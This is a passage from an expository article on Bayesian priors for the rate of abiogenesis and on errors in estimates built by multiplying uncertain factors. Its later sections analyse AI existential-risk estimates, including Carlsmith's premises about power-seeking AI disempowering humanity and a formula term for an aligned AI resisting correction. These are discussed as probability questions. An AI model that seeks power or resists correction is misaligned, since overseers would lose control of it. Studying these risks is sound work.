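If the rate is very high, life starts almost at once and the likelihood is 1. If the rate is very low, life hardly ever starts, but when it does start within the allowed time, every moment is equally probable. The likelihood is then $\Delta t_1/\Delta t_2$, and lowering the rate further does not change it. The ratio of the two levels, $R=\Delta t_2/\Delta t_1$, is the Bayes factor for a very high rate against a very low one. Spiegel and Turner calculated it for three sets of assumptions:

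| Scenario | Life started within | It could have taken up to | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 800 million years | 900 million years | 1.1 |
| Optimistic | 200 million years | 3 billion years | 15 |
| Hypothetical | 10 million years | 3 billion years | 300 |

By one common convention, a Bayes factor above 10 counts as strong evidence. Only the hypothetical scenario gives a factor well above 10, and Spiegel and Turner stress that no direct evidence puts life's origin as early as that scenario assumes.

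Researchers had already disagreed about the choice of $\Delta t_2$. Flambaum (2003), in *Comment on "Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth…"*, estimated that about ten crucial steps separate the simplest life from humans, which would leave no time for a late start. Lineweaver and Davis (2003), in *On the Nonobservability of Recent Biogenesis*, agreed that we can infer little from life's rapid start if it had to be that rapid. But they argued that life only had to begin a few billion years before observers evolved. If it had begun a billion years later, people might have evolved a billion years later too. They estimated that the Earth would stay habitable for about another two billion years, which suggests that a later start would have left enough time.

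Even in the optimistic scenario, the data barely distinguish between low rates. The likelihood is 0.067 at a rate of $10^{-22}$ per billion years and only 0.076 at 0.1 per billion years. It rises to 0.19 at a rate of 1, 0.86 at 10 and nearly 1 at 100. The next table combines this likelihood with three priors, which allow rates up to 1,000 per billion years. The lowest rate is 0.001 for the log-uniform and waiting-time priors.

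| Prior | Probability of a rate below 1 per billion years, before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Log-uniform | 50% | 9% |
| Uniform in the average waiting time | 99.9% | 99.4% |

In every row, the data reduce the odds of a low rate by a factor of 6 to 10, which is not enough to overcome a prior that starts at a thousand to one. Someone who saw only the first row would be very confident that life starts easily, and someone who saw only the last would be very confident that it doesn't. For the log-uniform prior, Spiegel and Turner give about 12%, but integrating their formula gives 9%.

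The bounds of such a prior can later be mistaken for a result. *Cometary impacts an unlikely pathway towards the origins of life on Earth* describes Bayesian analyses of life's early emergence as supporting a rate between 0.001 and 1,000 per billion years. Spiegel and Turner had assumed those two numbers as bounds to illustrate their calculation.

### Why the lower bound decides

Spiegel and Turner consider the log-uniform prior the most suitable of the three, since nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the rate. They tried lower bounds of $10^{-3}$, $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-22}$ per billion years. If every star has one Earth-like planet, these correspond roughly to life starting once per 200 stars, once in our galaxy and once in the observable universe.

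A simplified likelihood shows what the bound does. Suppose the likelihood has just two levels, with a sudden step at a rate of 1 per billion years, and is $R$ times higher above the step than below it. If a log-uniform prior covers $d$ decades (factors of ten) below the step and $u$ decades above it, the data multiply the weight of each upper decade by $R$, and the posterior probability of a low rate is

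$$P(\text{low})=\frac{d}{d+R\,u}$$

With three decades above the step, as in Spiegel and Turner's prior, the results are:

| | 3 decades below | 22 decades below | 100 decades below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 50% | 88% | 97% |
| $R=1.1$ | 48% | 87% | 97% |
| $R=15$ | 6% | 33% | 69% |
| $R=300$ | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |

In the optimistic scenario, $R=15$, the probability of a low rate rises from 6% to 69% as the lower bound falls, with no change in the data. It passes 50% when the prior extends 45 decades below the step, and approaches 100% as the lower bound approaches zero. With 22 decades below the step, raising the upper bound from a thousand to a million per billion years reduces the probability from 33% to 20%.

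The simplification leaves out the gradual rise in likelihood between rates of about 0.1 and 10. Integrating the full formula gives 9%, 38% and 73% instead of 6%, 33% and 69%. The gradual rise therefore explains only part of the gap between 6% and the 12% that Spiegel and Turner report.

The device that passed 20 trials posed the same problem, but an engineer might know from similar products that a failure rate of one in a billion is unrealistic. Nobody has comparable data from other planets to set a minimum rate of abiogenesis.

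Extremely low rates are not absurd. If life needed one particular RNA chain of 166 bases, the chance of assembling it at random would be $4^{-166}$, or about $10^{-100}$ per attempt. Even $10^{40}$ attempts would leave a chance of only $10^{-60}$. This is not an estimate of the rate, because many different chains might work and chemistry does not assemble them at random. It only shows how easily a calculation can produce a probability dozens of orders of magnitude below 1. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2026) uses information theory to argue that a first cell faced formidable barriers in the time available on the early Earth. Analysts have reason to keep very low rates in the prior if they find that argument persuasive, and to leave them out if they expect chemistry to favour life.

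Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, likewise found that life's appearance on Earth sets only weak lower limits on the probability of abiogenesis, and that the answer depends most on the choice of prior. A large number of habitable planets would not by itself make life common, because the chance of life on each could be correspondingly small.

Finding older traces of life also has a limited effect. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, measured how much information different discoveries would add. They found that evidence of an earlier start can add almost nothing once the time within which life is known to have begun, $\Delta t_1$, is much shorter than the average wait at the highest rate the prior allows. The numerator of the likelihood is then approximately $\lambda\,\Delta t_1$ at every allowed rate, so halving $\Delta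 t_1$ roughly halves the likelihood at all of them and leaves the posterior almost unchanged.

### From estimating a rate to comparing two hypotheses

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, rejected the log-uniform prior because there is no objective way to choose its lower bound. One of his alternatives starts from $f$, the fraction of times life would begin if the Earth's history ran many times. Because $f$ lies between 0 and 1, it needs no further bounds, and he gave it the Jeffreys prior.

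That prior removes an arbitrary choice, but it gives little probability to life being rare: 6% to values of $f$ below 1%, 0.06% to values below one in a million, and about two in a million to values below $10^{-11}$. Anyone who adopts it has almost ruled out a galaxy with a single living planet before looking at the Earth's fossils.

Kipping's other move was to stop estimating the rate and compare two extreme hypotheses: abiogenesis is either much faster or much slower than the time by which life had appeared on Earth. He also treated the evolution of intelligence as a second Poisson process with an unknown rate. The comparison uses three times:

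- $t_L$ runs from the Earth becoming habitable to the first evidence of life.
- $t_I$ runs from that evidence to the appearance of people.
- $T$ is the whole period in which the Earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years.

The evidence for fast abiogenesis is weakest if intelligence evolves very slowly, so Kipping used that case to find the minimum odds in its favor. If life starts at once and intelligence is slow, intelligence is equally likely to appear at any time in $T$. Life's true start could lie anywhere in the interval $t_L$, so the time from that start to the appearance of people is uncertain by the same amount. The probability that intelligence appears within that range is $t_L/T$.

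If both processes are slow, every pair of waiting times that adds up to less than $T$ is equally likely. On a graph with one waiting time on each axis, these pairs fill a triangle of area $T^2/2$, and the pairs that match the Earth's record fill a square of area $t_L^2$. The probability of a match is therefore $2t_L^2/T^2$, and dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{fast})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{slow})}\ \ge\ \frac{T}{2\,t_L}$$

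This holds when $T\ge 2t_L+t_I$. For later evidence of life, part of the square lies outside the triangle, and Kipping gives a longer formula.

Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, applied the formula to a new date. Moody and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that the last universal common ancestor, from which all known life descends, lived 4.2 billion years ago. Earlier dates for the first evidence of life make $t_L$ shorter and raise the odds:

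| Evidence | Age in billions of years | Minimum odds for fast abiogenesis |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Stromatolites in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

The result does not depend much on the other inputs. Kipping found that the odds stay above 11 to 1 for any possible value of $T$. They stay at about 10 to 1 or more even if an unknown civilisation existed 535 million years ago, which would shorten the time intelligence took to appear. If life began on Mars and travelled to Earth, the minimum is about 9 to 1. The formula would favour slow abiogenesis if the oldest evidence of life were less than 680 million years old.

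Kipping warns that further scrutiny may show the new date is wrong. It is a molecular-clock estimate, so its own effective prior needs checking. He adds that the result applies to planets with Earth-like conditions, which could be rare.

### Where the prior went

The odds of 13 to 1 do not depend on a prior over rates, because each hypothesis lies on a flat part of the likelihood. People who disagree completely about the rate can therefore accept the number. It is the same kind of ratio as $R$, which Spiegel and Turner had also calculated without a prior.

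Getting a probability from a Bayes factor requires multiplying it by prior odds. Kipping (2020) notes that the resulting odds equal the Bayes factor only if neither model is preferred beforehand. In that case, 13 to 1 means a 93% probability that abiogenesis is fast. The log-uniform prior with 3 decades above the step and 22 below gives prior odds of 3 to 22, which the same evidence raises to 1.8 to 1, or 64%. With 100 decades below the step, the probability is 28%. Choosing a lower bound therefore means choosing the prior odds, so the conclusion that abiogenesis is probably fast still depends on the prior.

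The definitions also contain part of the prior. "Fast" means a rate well above $1/t_L$, so its meaning depends on which evidence is used. The average wait must be much less than 940 million years with the Australian fossils, but much less than 200 million with the date of the common ancestor. The row with 13 to 1 therefore gives the odds for a stricter hypothesis than the row with 2.8 to 1.

Comparing only the two extremes also leaves out the rates between them. At a rate of 0.1 per billion years, life would start on 41% of planets like the Earth within 5.3 billion years, which most people would call common. Under the assumptions behind the minimum odds, the record favours the fast hypothesis over this rate by 11 to 1, and over a rate of once in the observable universe by 13 to 1. The record therefore supports fast abiogenesis, but it favours the moderately slow rate over the almost impossible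 one by only 1.2 to 1.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, returned to estimating the rate. They condition on everything an observer knows, including the observer's own existence, and treat that observer as selected from all the observers there are. For $N$ habitable planets, each with a window of length $T$, and life starting on ours at time $t_a$, their likelihood is proportional to

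$$\left(1-e^{-N\lambda T}\right)\times\frac{\lambda e^{-\lambda t_a}}{1-e^{-\lambda T}}$$

The second factor is a simplified version of Kipping's. Replacing $T$ in its denominator with the present age of the Earth gives the likelihood in Brewer's earlier paper. The three authors show that these versions are compatible and differ only in whether the present date counts as data or as background knowledge.

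The difference in strength is modest. With $t_a=0.5$ billion years, the value they use, the best-fitting rate is about 2 per billion years. With the present age of 4.5 billion years in the denominator, the data are 3.3 times as likely at that rate as at a very low one. With a window of 10 billion years, they are 7.4 times as likely. The curve is flat at low rates in both cases, and Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early start does not rule out pessimistic possibilities. This does not contradict Kipping's calculation, because a ratio of 13 to 1 is strong enough to matter to someone who began undecided between two hypotheses, but not to exclude a range of rates that might cover dozens of orders of magnitude.

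### Whether our existence is evidence

Besides the timing, we also know that life started on Earth at all. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this fact is uninformative, because any observer will find life on their own planet, so the probability of finding it is 1 whether abiogenesis is easy or hard.

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, objects that this confuses a known fact with a certain one. If a coin has landed heads three times, the result is now certain, but anyone testing whether the coin is fair still asks how probable three heads were before the tosses. He argues that the same applies to life on Earth, which he calls old evidence. His closest analogy is a person who wonders whether their parents used contraception. If the yearly chance of conception is 85% without contraception and 1% with it, and the two possibilities start out equally likely, the person's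 existence makes it 99% probable that the parents did not use it.

He then argues that the time abiogenesis needs depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star. Two unrelated timescales are unlikely to be similar, so abiogenesis should be either much faster or much slower than the habitable period. As a check, he compares about 3,000 radioactive half-lives with the length of a year and finds only 38 within a factor of ten of it. He gives life a probability near 1 if abiogenesis is easy and below 1/10 if it is hard. The Bayes factor is therefore above 10, which with equal priors gives a probability above 91% that abiogenesis is easy. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) accepts this reasoning and builds on it.

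The 91% follows from the equal priors and the definition of "hard", and does not depend on when life began. Whitmire agrees with Spiegel and Turner that the early date alone cannot settle the matter. The more serious problem is that his reasoning supports too strong a conclusion. If "hard" means a chance of $10^{-22}$ per planet, the Bayes factor is $10^{22}$, and a person could reject rare life with near certainty merely by noticing that they exist.

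Brewer and colleagues examine a likelihood of this kind, proportional to the chance of life at each site. It turns a log-uniform prior into a uniform posterior, so someone who had never seen the sky could conclude with 99.9% probability that life starts on more than one site in a thousand. They reject that conclusion. In their own likelihood, the existence of life contributes the factor $1-e^{-N\lambda T}$, which is close to 1 unless the rate is so low that there would probably be no life on any planet.

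The contraception analogy works because both kinds of couple live in the same world, and those who avoid contraception have more of the children. Abiogenesis is different because the rate is the same for all Earth-like planets, and the alternatives are a universe full of life and a universe with very little. Observers in either universe would find life on their own planet. People disagree about whether those observers should still favour the fuller universe, and fossils cannot settle this because the disagreement is about how to reason from one's own existence. On Brewer and colleagues' view, our existence still sets a lower bound for the prior. If the observable universe were all there is, the bound would be roughly $10^{-22}$ per billion years. The middle column of the earlier table uses this bound, and a low rate there keeps a probability of 33% in the optimistic scenario. A larger universe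 would push the bound lower.

### A second origin

People had to find themselves on a planet with life, but they did not have to find that life had started twice. Spiegel and Turner therefore calculated what would follow if life had also begun independently on Mars. They assumed the same rate on both planets and 500 million years in which life could start on Mars. The likelihood gains a new factor:

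$$\left(1-e^{-0.5\,\lambda}\right)\times\frac{1-e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t_1}}{1-e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t_2}}$$

At low rates the new factor is approximately $0.5\lambda$, so the likelihood falls tenfold for each tenfold drop in $\lambda$ instead of levelling off. Extending the prior to even lower rates therefore barely changes the posterior. The table gives the probability of a rate below 1 per billion years in the optimistic scenario, calculated with the full formulas.

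| Data | 3 decades below | 22 decades below | 100 decades below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early life on Earth | 9% | 38% | 73% |
| The same, plus a separate origin on Mars | 1% | 1% | 1% |

One more observation would thus make the lower bound irrelevant, which a more accurate date for the Earth's oldest life could not do. A separate origin of life on Earth, or on a planet around another star, would have a similar effect.

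For a discovery in a large survey, the likelihood must account for the number of planets searched. Finding life on one planet in a thousand would be strong evidence against rates far below one in a thousand, but it would not show that most planets have life. *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures* (2020) started from a pessimistic prior and considered a complete search within 100 light years. Detecting one sign of life raised the cut-off on the expected number of inhabited planets from about 0.001 to at least a million, while detecting none left the prior practically unchanged.

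According to Brewer's 2008 paper, one alternative to finding life elsewhere is a theory of abiogenesis good enough to let us calculate the rate directly. Chen and Kipping add that laboratory experiments might create life, though a survey of other planets seems the most direct way to measure how often it starts.

The result for Mars also depends on the two origins being separate. Meteorites can carry material between planets, so Martian microbes with the same genetic code as life on Earth might share its origin. If so, they would count as part of the first observation, and the lower bound would matter as much as before.

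## Estimates made by multiplying uncertain factors

The rate at which life begins is only one of the numbers needed to estimate how many planets have life. When people can't count something directly, they often split it into factors, estimate each one and multiply them to get a product-form estimate. The evidence for these factors often varies widely in quality, so an estimate can include several well-measured factors and still depend almost entirely on a guess about another.

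### Finding the factor that matters most

Suppose the makers of the device want to know how many injuries it will cause each year. They multiply the number of devices in use, the number of uses per device, the failure rate per use and the chance that a failure injures someone. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

$$\log(X_1X_2X_3X_4)=\log X_1+\log X_2+\log X_3+\log X_4$$

*Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (2015) uses the same step to combine risk factors in safety engineering. If the factors are independent, the variance of the product's logarithm is the sum of the variances of the factors' logarithms. With base-10 logarithms, a standard deviation of 1 corresponds to a factor of ten.

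| Factor | Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices in use | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1% |
| Uses per device | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2% |
| Chance that a failure injures someone | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Failure rate | 3 | 9 | 87% |
| Product | 3.2 | 10.34 | 100% |

The failure rate dominates because variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a factor with three times the standard deviation of another contributes nine times as much variance. If the company halved the standard deviations of the other three factors, the total standard deviation would fall only from 3.2 to 3.1. Halving the failure rate's standard deviation would reduce it to 1.9.

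An analyst can check any product in this way:

1. Express each factor's uncertainty as a standard deviation in orders of magnitude. If an expert gives a 90% range and the logarithm is roughly normal, this is $\log_{10}(\text{high}/\text{low})$ divided by 3.3. For a log-uniform prior, it is the number of orders of magnitude covered divided by $\sqrt{12}$.
2. Square the standard deviations and divide each square by their total, which gives the variance shares.
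3. Fix one factor at a time at its median and recompute the conclusion, to see how much of the uncertainty disappears.
4. Replace the widest factor's distribution with another that an informed person could hold, and see whether the conclusion changes.

The last step is to check whether the conclusion comes mainly from the prior. If the company has no data on the failure rate, the distribution for injuries is mostly the company's prior for that rate, rescaled by the other three factors.

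A factor can have a small share of the variance and still be wrong. The shares are calculated from the ranges the analyst assigns, so a doubtful factor can get a small share because its range is too narrow. If the company has underestimated the number of devices a thousandfold, its estimate of injuries is a thousand times too low, even though that factor has only 1% of the variance.

The calculation also assumes that the factors are independent, which may be false. A weak casing, for example, might make failures both more common and more dangerous. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of those two factors adds $2\times0.5\times3\times1=3$ to the variance and raises the total standard deviation to 3.7, while a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 2.7.

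Variance shares on a logarithmic scale work only for a pure product. If the company adds injuries from misuse to injuries from failures, the logarithm of the total no longer splits into one term per factor. Analysts then need variance-based indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. A factor's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that the factor explains alone:

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(E[Y\mid X_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

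To estimate a factor's own contribution to the output variance by simulation, the analyst fixes the factor at one value, averages the output over all the other factors, repeats this for many values of the factor, and takes the variance of the averages. The total index also includes every interaction that involves the factor. *Analytic sensitivity analysis for models with correlated input variables* (2017) gives the full decomposition for independent inputs, from single factors and pairs up to the interaction of all factors.

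Interactions also appear in a pure product if the analyst measures variance on the ordinary scale. If two independent factors each have a standard deviation twice their mean, the variance of their product, divided by its squared mean, is $(1+4)(1+4)-1=24$. Each factor contributes 4 on its own, and their interaction contributes the other 16. The usual shortcut for measurement errors, which adds the squared relative errors, would give 8. *An analytic method for sensitivity analysis of complex systems* (2016) warns that such first-order approximations are satisfactory for strongly nonlinear functions only when the inputs vary very little.

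### How the mean separates from the median

A product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithm follows a normal curve. *Charged-Particle Thermonuclear Reaction Rates* (2010) derives this from the central limit theorem, which says that a sum of many small contributions is approximately normal. If the natural logarithm has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

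$$\text{median}=e^{\mu},\qquad \text{mean}=e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

The median depends only on the centre, but the mean grows with the spread. If the standard deviation is $s$ orders of magnitude, the mean is $10^{1.15s^2}$ times the median.

| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Mean ÷ median | Half of the mean comes from the top |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 24% of outcomes |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 12% |
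| 1 | 14 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 23 billion | 1 in 400 billion |

The last row gives an impossible result if the quantity is a probability. If the device's median failure rate were one in a million, the mean would be 23,000 failures per use. Nearly all of that mean comes from failure rates above 1, which are impossible but have about 2% of the lognormal curve's probability. Cutting the curve off at 1 lowers the mean to 1.1%, which is still more than ten thousand times the median. Over four-fifths of this lower mean comes from failure rates above 10%, which have less than 3% of the probability.

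The mean of a wide product therefore depends on the shape of its upper tail, where there is usually no data. An expert's median and 90% range give almost no information about that tail. Even a short test can help a great deal if it provides evidence about the tail. Under the log-uniform prior from one in a million to 1, the device's mean failure rate fell from 7.2% to 0.5% after the 20 trials, because nearly all of the original mean came from high rates that the trials made improbable.

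### One event, or one among billions

Whether this sensitivity of the mean is a problem depends on the question. For an event that either happens once or doesn't happen, the mean of its probability is the only thing that matters. Suppose the event needs three steps, and each step's probability is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance and independently of the others. This gives eight equally likely combinations:

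| Steps with probability 0.9 | Combinations | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

Half the combinations give the event a probability below 1%. By the ordinary rules of probability, the event's probability is the average over all eight, 12.5%. Multiplying the three average probabilities, $0.5^3$, gives the same result, because the spread of the factors doesn't affect the answer when they are independent.

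Correlation does make a difference. If the three steps always have the same probability, either all 0.1 or all 0.9, the answer is $(0.729+0.001)/2$, or 36.5%. The distribution for each step is unchanged, but the event is almost three times as likely as it would be if the steps were independent.

The whole distribution matters when the question is whether something exists on at least one of many sites. Suppose there are a billion sites, and the chance for each is either one in a million or one in a trillion. The two possibilities are equally likely, and whichever is true applies to every site. The expected number of successes is about 500. Someone who used only the average chance would calculate a probability of $e^{-500}$ that every site is empty. The correct probability is about 50%, because if the chance is one in a trillion, there is almost certainly nothing on any of them. In general,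 with $N$ sites and a shared but uncertain chance $p$,

$$P(\text{none})=E\left[(1-p)^N\right]$$

Averaging $p$ before raising the bracket to the power $N$ gives a different answer from averaging afterwards. The uncertainty about $p$ does not average out over a billion sites, because they all share it. The Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in our galaxy, leads to a question of this kind.

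### Six premises about AI catastrophe

The best-known estimate of AI risk made by multiplying probabilities is in Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems that are very capable, make plans and understand what power would let them do would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here means a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential. He multiplied the probabilities of a series of premises, estimating each one on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true.

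| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do great damage, perhaps over a trillion dollars' worth | 65% |
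| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| Product | about 5% |

Carlsmith called these numbers subjective and unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He published the report in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The estimate of about 5% therefore comes from his prior, though the risk was at least about 1% across the range of values he tried.

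### Froolow's distributions

In "Dissolving AI Risk" (2022), Froolow, whose background is in health economics, argued that estimates like Carlsmith's were too high because they ignored the uncertainty in each step. Froolow borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the Drake equation in 2018. Froolow asked 42 readers of websites that often discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each step, and took the invention of advanced AI as given. A program then picked one person's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, and multiplied them. It did this 5,000 times.

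Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. Their arithmetic mean was 9.7%. The essay's headline figure was the geometric mean of odds, 1.6%. This average converts each probability $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, takes the mean of their logarithms, and converts the result back to a probability.

For a single event, 9.7% is the right figure. One commenter on the essay showed why with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chance. The chance that both land heads is therefore either 1% or 49%, and someone betting on it should use the average, 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. At that probability, a bet that wins $80 if both land heads and loses $20 otherwise looks bad, although it gains $5 on average.

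Another commenter found a contradiction in the essay's results. The essay gave a total risk of 1.6%, but also a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least $0.076\times0.35$, or about 2.7%, to the total, which is already more than 1.6%.

Froolow replied that the geometric mean of odds is a sensible default for combining forecasts, but that there was no principled reason to insist on it here. It does have a good record for pooling several people's forecasts of the same event. That record does not settle where in the calculation to use it, and the choice changes the result enormously:

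| How to combine the survey answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each step arithmetically, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average arithmetically | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

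Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from changing the kind of average and the point at which it is taken, as the table shows, although the essay presented the fall as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. The arithmetic mean also didn't require the 5,000 simulations. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the second row agrees with the simulated 9.7%.

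Mixing answers from different people also removes the correlation between each person's answers. In one commenter's example, Aida gives each of six steps a probability of 10%, and Bjorn gives each one 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a program instead picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the average is $0.545^6$, or 2.6%. The mixed estimate would make sense if their disagreements about the six steps were unrelated, but it makes little sense if Aida is more optimistic throughout because she expects AI systems to be easy to control.

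Froolow called this the strongest argument against the method. The survey showed more correlation than chance would produce, but mostly on the question of how hard it is to make AI systems behave as intended, and Froolow judged independence a reasonable approximation. The approximation is not very good for the arithmetic mean, which rises from 9.7% to 17.3% when each person's answers are kept together.

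The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step, as a commenter suggested, raised the geometric mean of odds to about 7%. Froolow had already replaced answers of 0% with 1%, because a 0% answer has odds of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. A smaller replacement, such as 0.1%, would have made the estimate lower.

Froolow defended the essay by saying that its main point was the distribution, not either average, because low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different policies. He compared this to a house with a 10% chance of fire each year. If the owner learns that houses wired by one electrician have a 50% risk and all others 1%, finding out who did the wiring becomes worthwhile, which the average risk would not have suggested. Froolow recommended more research on whether people could contain an AI system that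 was trying to take power for the same reason, since answers to that question best distinguished low totals from high ones.

This is a good argument for more research, but it doesn't show that the world is probably a low-risk one. An overall risk of 10% can mean that the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, or that it has a 90% chance of being 0.1% and a 10% chance of being 99.1%. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing which facts the uncertainty is about. The survey asked for single numbers, so an answer of 50% could mean that the outcome is like a coin toss, or that the problem is either easy or nearly hopeless and the person can't tell which. The spread of the 5,000 products mainly measures how much 42 people disagreed.

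### Conditional probabilities that ignore the condition

The probability that several steps all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This rule is exact, whether or not the steps are independent. In practice, estimates go wrong when people write down a conditional probability without imagining that the earlier steps have happened.

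The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, and $0.5^6$ is about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's original estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. Trump won the nomination.

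A simple model shows where such a calculation goes wrong. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. The chance of passing the first stage is 50%. A candidate who passes it is probably strong, so the chance rises to 82% at the second stage, 89% at the third, and about 90% after that. The product for all six stages is 27%, whereas using 50% at every stage gives 1.6%. The factors move together, as in the earlier three-step example. Arbital accepts that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. The mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only a 50% chance at each remaining one.

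Adding stages makes the problem worse, because people hesitate to give probabilities close to 1. If an event requires six steps, each with a true probability of 95%, its probability is 74%. Someone who cautiously writes 80% for each step gets 26%. The *Multiple stage fallacy* article quotes Yudkowsky's warning that enough stages can "drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero". He recommends not reasoning this way at all.

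That advice goes too far. Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman defends the estimate in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up, so he had no motive for adding stages. He argues that listing the steps makes people think them through and protects them from the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. Some outcomes do need many things to happen, and a direct guess at the total probability can hide that.

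Carlsmith discussed the problem and tried to correct for it. For example, he said that accepting the second and third premises greatly raised his probability for the fourth. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had tried to keep the versions consistent, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference.

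The three-premise version helps locate disagreements. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI researcher Nate Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, or 17 times Carlsmith's total. The first premise, on whether the technology arrives by 2070, accounts for a factor of only 1.3. The premise about how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power accounts for a factor of 2.7, and the one about whether power-seeking systems would disempower humanity accounts for 4.8. On a logarithmic scale, about 90% of the disagreement is over the last two premises, so better forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive would do little to bring the estimates together.

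### Routes that the product leaves out

A product covers only the route it describes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the full probability of an existential outcome $E$ in two parts, one with a specified AI catastrophe $C$ and one without it:

$$P(E)=P(E\cap C)+P(E\cap \text{not }C)$$

The second part could include a gradual and permanent loss of human control without a catastrophe. Anyone who leaves this part out assumes its probability is zero. Carlsmith called his product a lower bound for this reason. He said that someone might, for instance, build dangerous systems out of curiosity without any strong incentive, and suggested adding a percentage point or two. Soares also put some probability on routes outside the three premises and thought his 77% was probably too low.

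*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes two routes in its formula:

$$p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of transformative AI, $p_2$ that it takes over, $p_3$ that its goals are misaligned with human ones, and $p_4$ that an aligned AI still resists correction. If all four are 50%, the first route gives 12.5% and the second adds 6.25%.

Adding routes to an outcome can also inflate an estimate of its probability. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this reverse of the problem with stages. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 1%, the probability that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. Someone who is reluctant to go below 5% for any route gets 40%. The same person's estimate can therefore be pushed in opposite directions, depending on whether they first think of a list of steps or a list of routes.

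Changing the model's structure can also lower the estimated risk. In a later essay, Froolow added the possibility that researchers learn to make AI systems reliably safe before a catastrophe. This lowered the estimate from 9.8% to 6.7%, with the survey's probabilities for the steps unchanged. Varying the numbers inside a fixed formula would not have revealed this effect. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that for catastrophic AI risks both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters are in dispute.

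### Layers of protection that fail together

Some risk models multiply the chances that successive safeguards fail. Safety engineers picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far this reasoning applies to AI safety techniques. Two techniques that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 5.5% of the time if their failures have a correlation of 0.5.

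Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, applies a similar criticism to a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. In their model, humanity survives if any one of four things happens:

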